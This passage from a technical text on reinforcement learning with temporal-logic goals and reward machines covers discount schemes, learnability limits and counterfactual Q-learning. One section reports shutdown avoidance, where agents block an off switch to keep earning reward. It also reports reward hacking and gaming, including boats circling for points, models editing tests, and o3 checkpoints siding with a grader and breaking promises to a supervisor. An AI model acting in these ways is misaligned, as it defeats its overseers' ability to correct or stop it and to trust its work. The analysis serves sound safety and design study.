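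A Büchi goal requires only that accepting visits never stop. The obvious reward is 1 for each accepting visit, as in the resetting loop for repeated deliveries in the corridor, but this reward also depends on how frequent the visits are.

Voloshin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two policies. With probability 0.9, policy X makes an accepting visit on every step, and otherwise it never makes one. (They allow any probability above one half.) Policy Y always makes an accepting visit on every second step. Y satisfies the goal with certainty, so it is the better policy. If the first possible visit is on the first step, the returns are

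$$V_X = \frac{0.9}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_Y = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

| Discount factor | X | Y | X divided by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.3 | 1.71 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 50.3 | 1.79 |
| 0.999 | 900 | 500.3 | 1.80 |

Raising the discount factor slightly increases X's lead over Y, the reliable policy, even though it makes the agent more patient. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the comparison approaches one of average reward per step, which is 0.9 for X and 0.5 for Y.

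Voloshin and colleagues write that no discount factor avoids the mistake. That is slightly too strong for these numbers, since Y has the higher return when $\gamma$ is below 1/9. But an agent that short-sighted would be useless for most tasks, and it would still make the mistake if X were somewhat more reliable. For any $\gamma$ above 0, X has the higher return if its probability of success is above $1/(1+\gamma)$.

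X is wrong for the goal as written in the formula, which requires only that deliveries continue forever, however slowly. A designer who wants as many coffee deliveries as possible might still reasonably prefer X.

### Capping the total at the probability of success

Hahn and colleagues repair the reward by limiting how much any run can earn:

1. Form the product of the environment and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.
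2. Add a target state that the agent can never leave.
3. On each accepting transition, send the agent to the target with a small probability $1-\zeta$. Otherwise the run continues as usual.
4. Give a reward of 1 on every step in the target and 0 everywhere else, and maximise the long-run average reward.

A run that reaches the target has an average reward of 1, however late it arrives, and any other run has an average of 0. A policy's expected average reward is therefore its probability of reaching the target. A single undiscounted reward of 1 on arrival would give the same expected value.

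A run with $k$ accepting transitions reaches the target with probability $1-\zeta^k$. This approaches 1 as $k$ grows, so a run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1. Y has a value of 1 and X has a value of 0.9, whatever $\zeta$ is.

The scheme overvalues runs that accept for a while and then stop. With $\zeta = 0.99$, a policy that makes 40 accepting transitions and then fails has a value of 0.33 instead of 0. Hahn and colleagues prove that the error is at most $(1-\zeta)f$, where $f$ is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its permanent pattern. If $\zeta$ is close enough to 1, this error is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest, so the agent chooses correctly. The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. If some policy satisfies the goal with certainty,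 any $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 works in theory, because only such policies have a value of exactly 1.

A model checker with full access to each of the 21 small test models confirmed the probabilities that the method learned. In one model, the agent chooses between a chain of states that accepts at every step but ends in failure, and a chain that accepts only when the agent reaches its end. In theory, any $\zeta$ should work, but at low values Q-learning rated the two choices as equally good, because the agent almost always reached the target before the first chain ended. The estimated value of the first chain fell to its true value of 0 only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

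A high $\zeta$ also delays the reward. When $\zeta$ is 0.99, the agent needs 100 accepting transitions on average to reach the target, and when it is 0.9999, the agent needs 10,000. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) identify this delay as the method's main drawback because it requires long training episodes. They reshape the reward so that it arrives earlier, and show that the result is equivalent to a discounted reward with a "biased" discount.

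A short calculation shows how a discount can replace the random jump. Instead of sending the agent to the target with probability $1-\zeta$, pay it $1-\zeta$ at each accepting transition and multiply all later rewards by $\zeta$. A run with $k$ accepting transitions then earns

$$(1-\zeta)(1 + \zeta + \dots + \zeta^{k-1}) = 1-\zeta^k,$$

which is the probability of reaching the target in the original scheme.

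Bozkurt and colleagues also give the reward in small amounts, but they discount slightly in non-accepting states too. In an accepting state, the reward is $1-\gamma_B$ and the discount factor is $\gamma_B$. In every other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, which is much closer to 1. The return never exceeds 1, and it approaches the satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided that $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ approaches 0.

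Their experiments use $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$. Policy X then has a value of 0.9. Policy Y's value satisfies $v = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.99999\,v$, so $v \approx 0.999$ and the agent chooses Y. If both factors were 0.99, Y's value would be only 0.50, because the scheme would only multiply the original reward by 0.01.

Long gaps between visits can still cause a mistake. If a policy is certain to succeed but has 1,000 non-accepting steps between visits, its value is also about 0.50, and the agent would prefer X. A larger $\gamma$ would correct this, but the designer would need to know roughly how long the gaps are.

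Bozkurt and colleagues keep $\gamma$ below 1 because of how Q-learning handles estimates that start too high. In an unrewarded sink, these estimates fall slowly, as they did in the 2018 coffee machine. Without discounting, estimates that all start at 1 never fall, because every learning target is also 1. With $\gamma = 0.99999$, they take about 69,000 full rounds of updates to halve, even at a learning rate of 1. Starting the estimates at 0 avoids this problem.

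They tested the scheme on a grid where the robot moves sideways by accident 20% of the time. The task was to reach a safe cell and stay there without ever entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned to avoid the shortest route, which carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, and take another that almost surely succeeds. In a second test, the robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and to notify an adult if it woke the baby. The automaton for this goal had 47 states, and the product MDP had 940.

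Eventual discounting, by Voloshin and colleagues, is simpler. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it visits an accepting state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ applies only at those visits, so the time between them isn't discounted. At $\gamma = 0.99$, X still earns 90, but Y now earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 100$.

The raw total can therefore be as high as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ gives $1-\gamma^k$ for a run with $k$ accepting visits, the same as in Hahn and colleagues' scheme with $\zeta = \gamma$. Voloshin and colleagues prove that for any policy with satisfaction probability $P$ and eventually discounted value $V$,

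$$P \;\le\; (1-\gamma)V \;\le\; P + O\,\log\frac{1}{\gamma},$$

where $O$ is the expected number of accepting visits on runs that fail. If failing runs make five accepting visits on average, the error at $\gamma = 0.99$ is at most 0.05.

| Scheme | X | Y | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per accepting visit, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 90 | 50.3 | 100 |
| Jump to a target, any $\zeta$ | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 |
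| Eventual discounting, $\gamma = 0.99$, multiplied by 0.01 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

In a finite environment, $O$ has an upper limit across all deterministic policies, so choosing $\gamma$ close enough to 1 brings the agent's satisfaction probability as close as desired to the best possible. With infinitely many policies, $O$ may have no upper limit. Some policies may complete the cycle an enormous number of times before failing, and no realistic test would distinguish them from policies that succeed.

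Capping the total also removes most of the agent's incentive to act quickly. Under eventual discounting, visiting an accepting state on every step is worth no more than visiting one on every thousandth step. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines a Büchi goal with discounted reward by putting the goal first and using the reward to choose among the policies that are best for it.

There may then be no best policy. Suppose the agent chooses between $a$, which gives a reward of 1, and $b$, which gives 0, and has to choose $b$ infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing $b$ on every 50th step gives a return of about 9.994. Choosing $b$ less often always gives a higher return, but reaching 10 would require never choosing it.

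### No discounted reward works in every environment

Each of these schemes has a parameter that must be close enough to 1, and the designer can't tell how close without knowing the transition probabilities. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that ordinary discounted reward machines can't avoid this problem, even when the goal is only to reach some state eventually. For some sets of states and actions, whatever reward machine and discount factor the designer chooses, there are transition probabilities under which the best policy for the reward isn't the best for the goal. This holds even if the reward can depend on the entire history.

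The proof uses a choice between a quick, risky action and a slow, certain one. Suppose the quick action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it. The slow action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.001 on each step, so it is certain to succeed eventually. With a one-off reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the slow action has a value of only 0.09, while the quick one has a value of 0.9. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99999 increases the slow action's value to 0.99, but if the probability of reaching the goal on each step is one in a million, its value falls back to 0.09.

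This also affects goals that can be completed. If the reward machine for coffee delivery has a terminal state and rewards are discounted, the optimal policy may not maximise the probability of delivery, because a quick attempt can have a higher expected return than a slower, more reliable one.

Long-run average reward solves the problem for simple goals. For "eventually reach the goal", Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives 0 until the agent arrives and 1 on every step afterwards (a rewarded sink). The average reward then equals the probability of arriving. For "always avoid $d$", the machine gives 1 on every step until the first violation and 0 from then on. Under this measure, policies P and Q from the start of the section have values of 0.5 and 0, their true probabilities of success.

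This doesn't extend to "infinitely often $b$", at least for machines that read only labels. To encode that goal, such a machine must give a higher average reward when $b$ always holds than when it never does. But if $b$ holds infinitely often but rarely enough, the average reward is close to what it would be if $b$ never held. An agent maximizing average reward then prefers an action that makes $b$ hold constantly with probability 0.99 to one that guarantees $b$ holds infinitely often, but rarely.

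### What an agent can't learn from finite data

Even with a perfect reward, the agent may not be able to find the best policy in a predictable amount of time. The usual standard is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. For any tolerance $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the agent must find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Such guarantees are possible for discounted reward, but Alur and colleagues prove that they are impossible for safety goals.

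Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL goal has an efficient PAC guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has satisfied it. This condition holds for "avoid $d$ for 100 steps", but not for "always avoid $d$", "keep visiting A and B" or even "eventually deliver coffee".

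Their argument uses two environments that look alike. In each, the agent starts in a state where both actions usually do nothing. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability $p$ and action 2 leads to a trap with probability $p$. In the second, the actions are the other way round. Until the agent leaves the starting state at least once, it can only guess which environment it is in. To be right with probability $1-\delta$, it needs at least

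$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 1,600 if $p$ is 0.001 and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be as small as we like, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on this pair of environments, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. As $p$ fell, the two-discount method of Bozkurt and colleagues needed many more samples to reach a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy. The other algorithms behaved similarly.

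The difficulty is especially stark for "always" goals. In an example from Littman and colleagues, each of two actions keeps the agent in a good state with some probability. If that probability is 1 for the first action and 0.999999 for the second, always choosing the first is certain to satisfy the goal, while always choosing the second is certain to fail eventually. Yet a million trials of the second action have a 37% chance of showing no failure.

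These are worst-case results, and Yang and colleagues list several ways around them. A designer who knows the smallest possible transition probability can calculate how many samples are enough. An algorithm can report the best bound it has found so far, though this bound may be uninformative. The designer can also change the goal, for example by adding a deadline.

Littman and colleagues change the goal by giving each temporal operator a random time limit. Their version of "always $g$" requires $g$ to hold only until the time limit expires, which has a fixed chance of happening on each step. If that chance is 10% and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the good state, it succeeds about 91% of the time, compared with 0% under the original goal. A small error in the estimated transition probabilities now causes only a small error in the value.

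If the window closes with probability $1-\gamma$ after each safe step, it closes before the first breakage with probability $1-\gamma^{T-1}$. This equals $1-\gamma$ times the discounted return from the machine that gives a reward of 1 per safe step. That return therefore measures safety over a random finite period instead of forever.

### Average reward through a reward machine

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* that a machine that reads states and actions, instead of only labels, can express every LTL goal through average reward. Alur and colleagues had left this question open.

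Some goals need a reward with memory. Suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then drives on forever gets the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, because a single visit has no effect on the average. A reward machine can distinguish the two with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, and a reward of 1 per step only in the one-visit state.

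The general construction rewards the agent for following a routine that satisfies the goal:

1. In the product of the environment and the automaton, find sets of states in which the agent can stay forever and satisfy the goal by taking one fixed action in each state.
2. Choose a collection of these routines that covers every state belonging to one.
3. Give a reward of 1 on every step the agent spends in a covered state.
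4. If the agent departs from the chosen action in such a state, move to an unrewarded sink.

Policy Y now has an average reward of 1, because its non-accepting steps also belong to the routine, while X has an average of at most 0.9. Without the fourth rule, an agent could collect the reward while making no progress. For example, if the routine alternates between A and B, an agent that can wait at A would get 1 per step for waiting there.

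This version requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The general version requires neither. Its machine records every transition the agent has seen, updates the routines to match, and lets the agent earn reward again after a deviation if the agent discovers a new transition.

The record makes the machine exponentially large. In the four-cell corridor with a two-state automaton, the product has eight states and two actions, so there are $8 \times 2 \times 8 = 128$ conceivable transitions and up to $2^{128}$ possible records. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only the automaton's states and one sink. Either way, the machine is specific to one environment's states and actions, so it is harder to reuse in another environment than a machine that reads only labels.

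*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also combines average reward with Büchi automata, for tasks that continue indefinitely.

Le and colleagues learn the best policy for average reward by solving a series of discounted problems. The $k$-th has a discount factor of $1-1/k$, and the tolerance and chance of failure shrink as $k$ grows. Raising the discount factor works here, although it didn't help with X and Y, because it brings the objective closer to the new machine's average reward, which is the right quantity to maximise. With probability 1, every policy from some point in the series onwards is optimal. The algorithm doesn't indicate when it has reached that point, which is consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues.

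## What continued reward gives an agent reason to do

After delivering the coffee in the four-cell corridor, an agent gains from staying switched on only if it can still earn reward. Suppose that before each later step someone switches the agent off with probability $h$, which ends all reward, and that the agent could prevent the switch-off, for example by blocking the switch.

### What preventing a shutdown is worth

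Start counting at the delivery and include its reward of 1. In a rewarded sink, the agent gets 1 now and, if it is still on, is in the same position one step later. Its value $V$ therefore satisfies

$$V = 1 + \gamma(1-h)V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from the delivery onward, and has probability $h$ of being shut down at each step, its expected return from the delivery is $1/(1-\gamma(1-h))$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 100 if $h$ is 0 and 16.8 if $h$ is 0.05, so preventing shutdown is worth about 83 times as much as the delivery. In the resetting loop, the agent has to stay on for six steps to make the next delivery, so the expected return is $1/(1-(\gamma(1-h))^6)$. A one-off reward for the delivery is worth 1 whether or not the agent is shut down afterward.

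| Ending | Value at delivery, $h = 0$ | Value at delivery, $h = 0.05$ | Gain from preventing shutdown after the delivery | Gain from preventing it from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state or unrewarded sink | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Sink giving 1 per step | 100 | 16.8 | 83.2 | 83.0 |
| Resetting loop | 17.1 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 13.9 |

These gains are large compared with the penalties a designer might add. A penalty of 10 for tampering with the switch would deter neither the agent in the rewarded sink nor the one in the loop. Even if the risk of shutdown is low, with $h = 0.001$, preventing shutdown is worth 9 in the rewarded sink.

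If the sink's reward is scaled down to $1-\gamma$ per step, the delivery and everything after it are worth 1 in total, and the gain falls to 0.83. A penalty of 1 is then enough to deter tampering, but most of the task's value still depends on what happens after the task is done.

The two kinds of continued reward differ in how much reward the agent loses by acting on this incentive. In the rewarded sink, the agent receives reward on every step wherever it is, so it loses none by walking to the switch. In the loop, the walk delays the next delivery. With $h = 0.05$, a detour that ends back at the office is still worth making if it takes at most 32 steps. That limit is more than five times the length of a delivery round.

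The last column of the table shows that a one-off reward doesn't remove the incentive to avoid shutdown before the task is complete. The agent starts four steps away from its reward, and a shutdown along the way would prevent the delivery. The gain from avoiding shutdown is small here because the corridor is short. For a task that takes 100 steps, the one-off reward is worth 0.37 at the start without the risk of shutdown and 0.002 with it, so nearly all of the value depends on staying on. Choosing what happens after the goal is reached therefore can't make the agent accept interruption in the middle of a task.

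This all assumes that a shutdown stops the reward, which is also a modelling choice. If "off" is an ordinary environment state and the run continues, a machine in a rewarded sink keeps giving 1 per step to an agent that is off. The value is then 100 with or without a shutdown, so the agent has no reason to protect itself after the delivery. A learner that treats a shutdown as a truncation, and bootstraps past it, makes a similar assumption. In the loop, a shutdown still stops the reward, because an agent that is off can't fetch more coffee.

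### Indifference after completion

With no reward left to earn, the agent has no reason to resist a shutdown or to cooperate with one. Standing still, accidentally blocking the off switch, and walking over the decorations it avoided on the way to the goal all earn the same reward. A terminal state ends the episode in the model, but a real robot would still be in the office with its motors on, and something other than the reward would have to stop it.

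A designer who wants the agent to tidy up or park has to include that in the task. For example, the delivery could lead to another machine state, in which returning to cell 2 gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent then has a reason to keep running for two more steps, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $h = 0.05$, preventing shutdown after the delivery is worth only about 0.01. Rewarding a definite last step therefore gives the agent far less incentive to keep running than rewarding every step.

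Indifference is also fragile, since any small reward or penalty breaks the tie. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 0.01 per step to encourage speed, and the penalty continues in the sink after the delivery. An agent that expects to run forever then faces a total discounted penalty of 0.99, which it can avoid by switching itself off immediately.

A higher per-step penalty makes ending early attractive before the delivery too, much as it made breaking a decoration the best policy in the earlier corridor example. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the delivery is worth 0.97 from the start, and the discounted penalties for the four steps it takes total 3.94 times the per-step penalty. If the per-step penalty is above about 0.25, an agent that can switch itself off does best to do so at once. Designers usually add such a penalty to make the agent complete its task faster, but whether it does depends on which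 ways of ending early the environment offers.

### Optimal policies and terminal states

The corridor calculation covers only particular machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what optimal policies do about shutdown across reward functions in general. It uses a finite MDP where the agent sees the full state and rewards are attached to states. It defines a terminal state as one where every action leads back to the same state. Such a state can carry any reward, so it is closer to a sink than to the end of an episode.

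They consider an agent that maximises long-run average reward. To say what is optimal under "most" reward functions, they take one reward function, rearrange which states get which rewards, and count the arrangements. For example, suppose the corridor has no coffee but has an off switch, which leads to an "off" state that the agent can't leave. If one of the five states gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, there are five arrangements, and shutting down is the best policy only in the one that rewards "off". In the other four, the agent can earn a positive average by staying in the rewarded cell or repeatedly returning to it.

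Any reward function that makes "off" the best place to end up can be turned into one that favours survival by swapping the reward of "off" with that of a state where the agent could stay instead. This pairs each reward function that favours shutdown with a different one that favours survival, so those that favour shutdown can't be in the majority. With more states to stay in, the share that favours survival usually grows. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where one direction leads straight to a ghost and a "game over" state, while the others lead to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions look nothing like the game's score, but most still favour the other directions.

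The result depends heavily on the agent maximizing average reward. For discount factors below 1, Turner and colleagues need a stronger condition, roughly that the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after the other. They also prove their theorems only for optimal policies, and note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable.

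Optimal policies also don't always go where the agent has the most options. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. In one small environment with rewards drawn at random, the action that leads to more power (0.75 compared with 0.67) is optimal only a third of the time.

The theorem's main limitation for designers is that they don't choose reward machines by shuffling rewards. A machine that gives one reward for a delivery and 0 afterwards has an average reward of 0 under every policy, so shutdown and survival tie. The theorem allows for this, because ties count for neither side. The theorem gives a reason to expect that a reward function chosen without considering shutdown will favour avoiding it, and the rewarded sink produced by compiling "eventually deliver coffee" is a good example. But a designer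 can calculate whether a particular machine favours avoiding shutdown.

### Agents that circled for reward

Researchers have seen agents settle into rewarded loops. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

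In an earlier case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it gained reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

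In both cases the agent could collect the reward repeatedly before completing the task, so making completion a terminal state would not have helped. It can even make things worse, because finishing then stops the agent from collecting more reward. Suppose the boat can hit a target every ten steps for a reward of 1, while finishing the race gives a single reward and ends the game. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return from circling is about 10.5, measured from the first hit. Finishing is better only if its reward is larger than that, even when the finish line is as close as the next target. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the reward has to be more than 100.

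The same problem can arise in the corridor. Suppose a designer adds a reward of 0.1 each time the agent enters the coffee square, to help it learn, and keeps the reward of 1 for delivery, which ends the episode. Counting from the first visit, stepping on and off the coffee square forever is worth 0.53 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 5.03 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while going on to deliver the coffee is worth 0.83 and 1.07. The agent therefore delivers the coffee at $\gamma = 0.9$ but never does at $\gamma = 0.99$.

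Designers make mistakes like this because one-off rewards are hard to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise matches the true task, but that designers often replace it with more frequent rewards found by trial and error. DeepMind (2020) cites the boat as a case where rewarding intermediate progress changed the optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already traced several well-known failures to extra rewards that lack a particular mathematical form.

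A reward machine makes these loops easier to prevent. In the corridor, the designer can attach the 0.1 to the transition from "no coffee yet" to "coffee in hand", which the agent can take only once. In the lagoon, a machine with eight states, one for each set of targets already hit, would reward each target only the first time, so circling could earn at most 3. But the designer has to anticipate the loop. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a designer may forget to penalise some unwanted change to the environment, or the agent may find an unintended way to collect reward, and that reward machines "in general do not address this problem". They add only that the machines may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time.

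### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The main objection to arguing from which behaviour earns the most reward is that a trained agent may not be trying to earn it. Turner himself raised this objection in a later essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward in deep reinforcement learning mainly acts as a training signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it, so the trained agent will not necessarily value reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

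Turner limits the objection to policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network's behaviour directly and doesn't plan with a model of the reward. But a planner that computes the best policy for a known product MDP maximises reward by construction, and tabular Q-learning with enough exploration ends up with the same policy. If the off switch is part of the environment and the machine has a rewarded sink, that policy will block the switch.

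But if the training environment had no switch, the agent's table has no learned values for using one. If every training episode ended at the delivery, the table has no learned values for the time afterwards either. The agent's behaviour in those situations depends on the starting values or, in a neural network, on how it generalises from other states. I would not use the figure of 83 to predict how such an agent behaves.

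A trained agent can also pursue something that coincided with reward in training. One agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

Large language models now provide some direct evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition is narrower in one respect than Turner's, which doesn't require the agent to represent reward. The CoastRunners boat arguably meets Turner's definition, since it pursued points instead of finishing the race, but nothing suggests that it had any concept of a scoring process.

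A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically when the users and the grader prefer the same output. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and the users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. If both copies mostly follow the grader, they write in different styles, and the size of the difference measures reward-seeking. The preferences were put in training documents because a model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

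They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on, whether the grader was in conflict with the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between the other parties.

A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

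| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint breaks its promise | Late checkpoint breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

Each time, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences, so the late checkpoint was mostly following the grader rather than its developer. The results were similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

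Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models on coding tasks, and both learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

This counts against a strong version of the objection, in which training never produces agents that care about what gets rewarded. The shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, includes a case close to Turner's own definition. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. (It is one hand-picked example.)

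The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method doesn't show whether a model pursues approval as an end or as a means to something else. The study also provides little evidence about the rewarded sink, because Højmark and colleagues measured whose preferences a model follows within a task and did not test whether it would act to keep receiving reward afterwards.

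The tendency also seems to vary a lot between models. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, but found it harder than expected to get reinforcement learning to produce cheating. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they started with tend not to carry the habit from one problem to the next. In their fine-tuning experiments, the GPT-OSS family, which includes the model with the 86-point gap, carried it over much more readily.

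## Learning from counterfactual experience

The simplest way to learn a policy is to run ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP. The learner stores a value $\tilde q(s,u,a)$ for each environment state $s$, machine state $u$ and action $a$. After each step, it updates only the value for the machine state that the machine was actually in. An agent that wanders around the office for thousands of steps without coffee therefore learns nothing about delivering it.

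Toro Icarte and colleagues use those steps in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). The learner has access to the machine's transition and reward functions, so it can calculate the reward the same step would have earned in any other machine state. It then learns from all these experiences at once.

### The algorithm

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to $s'$, and the step has the label $\sigma$. If the machine had been in state $\bar u$, it would have given the reward $\bar r = \delta_r(\bar u)(s,a,s')$ and moved to $\bar u' = \delta_u(\bar u, \sigma)$. CRM creates one such experience for every non-terminal machine state:

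$$E = \bigl\{\bigl(\langle s,\bar u\rangle,\; a,\; \bar r,\; \langle s',\bar u'\rangle\bigr) : \bar u \in U\bigr\}.$$

Each experience lists the supposed starting pair, the action, the reward and the next pair. One of them is the real experience. With a table of values, a step of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Choose an action for the real pair $\langle s,u\rangle$, usually the one with the highest value and occasionally a random one.
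2. Take the action, observe $s'$ and compute the label.
3. For every $\bar u$ in $U$, compute the reward $\bar r$ and the next machine state $\bar u'$.
4. Move $\tilde q(s,\bar u,a)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $\bar r$ if $s'$ or $\bar u'$ is terminal, and towards $\bar r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',\bar u',a')$ otherwise.
5. Move the real machine to its next state, and continue until the real episode ends.

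Plain Q-learning does the third and fourth steps only for the state the reward machine is actually in. The change takes two extra lines in the pseudocode of Toro Icarte and colleagues.

### A trip to the office without coffee

Suppose the agent starts in cell 2 of the four-cell corridor, where the coffee is in cell 1 and the office is in cell 4. It walks right to the office without coffee. The last move, from cell 3 to cell 4, has the label $\{o\}$ and produces two experiences.

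| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | Learning target, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, no coffee (real) | 0 | $u_0$ | 0.9 times the best value in $\langle 4, u_0\rangle$ |
| $u_1$, coffee in hand (counterfactual) | 1 | terminal | 1 |

Plain Q-learning uses only the first row, from which the agent learns that going to the office without coffee brings no reward. CRM also uses the second row, from which the agent learns how to finish a delivery.

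All values start at 0, and the learning rate is 1, which is safe here because the corridor is deterministic. After this trip, going right from cell 3 with coffee has a value of 1. If the agent walks back to cell 2 and repeats the trip, going right from cell 2 with coffee gets a value of 0.9. The first time the agent picks up coffee and returns to cell 2, it already has the right values for the rest of the route, while a plain Q-learner would still have only zeros.

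From then on, each delivery by the shortest route extends the learned values back by one move. The plain learner needs four deliveries to learn the whole route, while the CRM learner, after its two trips without coffee, needs two.

### Why CRM still converges

Q-learning relies on each update using a next state drawn from the right distribution. Counterfactual updates meet this condition because the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$ whatever the machine state is. The observed $s'$ is therefore a valid sample for $\langle s,\bar u\rangle$ as well as for the real pair, and the label then determines the reward and the next machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that the standard convergence proof applies directly, so tabular CRM converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

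The argument fails if the machine state affects what the actions do. For example, if carrying coffee made the agent more likely to slip, steps taken without coffee would be misleading samples for steps taken with it.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem of this kind. In one of its environments, a patient's symptoms get worse with probability 0.75 on each step until the agent has made four visits to gene sites in the right order. After that, the symptoms improve with probability 0.75. An automaton that tracks the visits needs five states, and only the last has the improved dynamics. A step from before the change can safely update only the first four states, and a step from after it only the fifth. Corazza and colleagues therefore limit counterfactual updates to automaton states with the same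 transition probabilities.

### One Q-function or several

CRM is a simpler version of Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018. QRM keeps a separate Q-function $\tilde q_u$ for each machine state and uses every environment step to update all of them:

$$\tilde q_u(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde q_u(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(\delta_r(u)(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q_{u'}(s',a') - \tilde q_u(s,a)\Bigr), \qquad u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')).$$

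When the label moves the machine from $u$ to $u'$, the target for $u$'s Q-function is computed from the Q-function for $u'$. If $u'$ is terminal, the target is the reward alone. In the tabular case, QRM and CRM are the same algorithm, because splitting CRM's table by machine state gives exactly QRM's Q-functions. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same correspondence in their 2018 convergence proof, which shows that each QRM update is a Q-learning update on the product MDP.

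The two methods differ when they use neural networks, because QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. In a test on the water world, a continuous environment with moving balls, they performed about equally well, but CRM needed a bigger network, with three layers of 1,024 units compared with six layers of 64 units for each of QRM's networks. CRM's network therefore has about 100 times as many connections between hidden layers as each QRM network.

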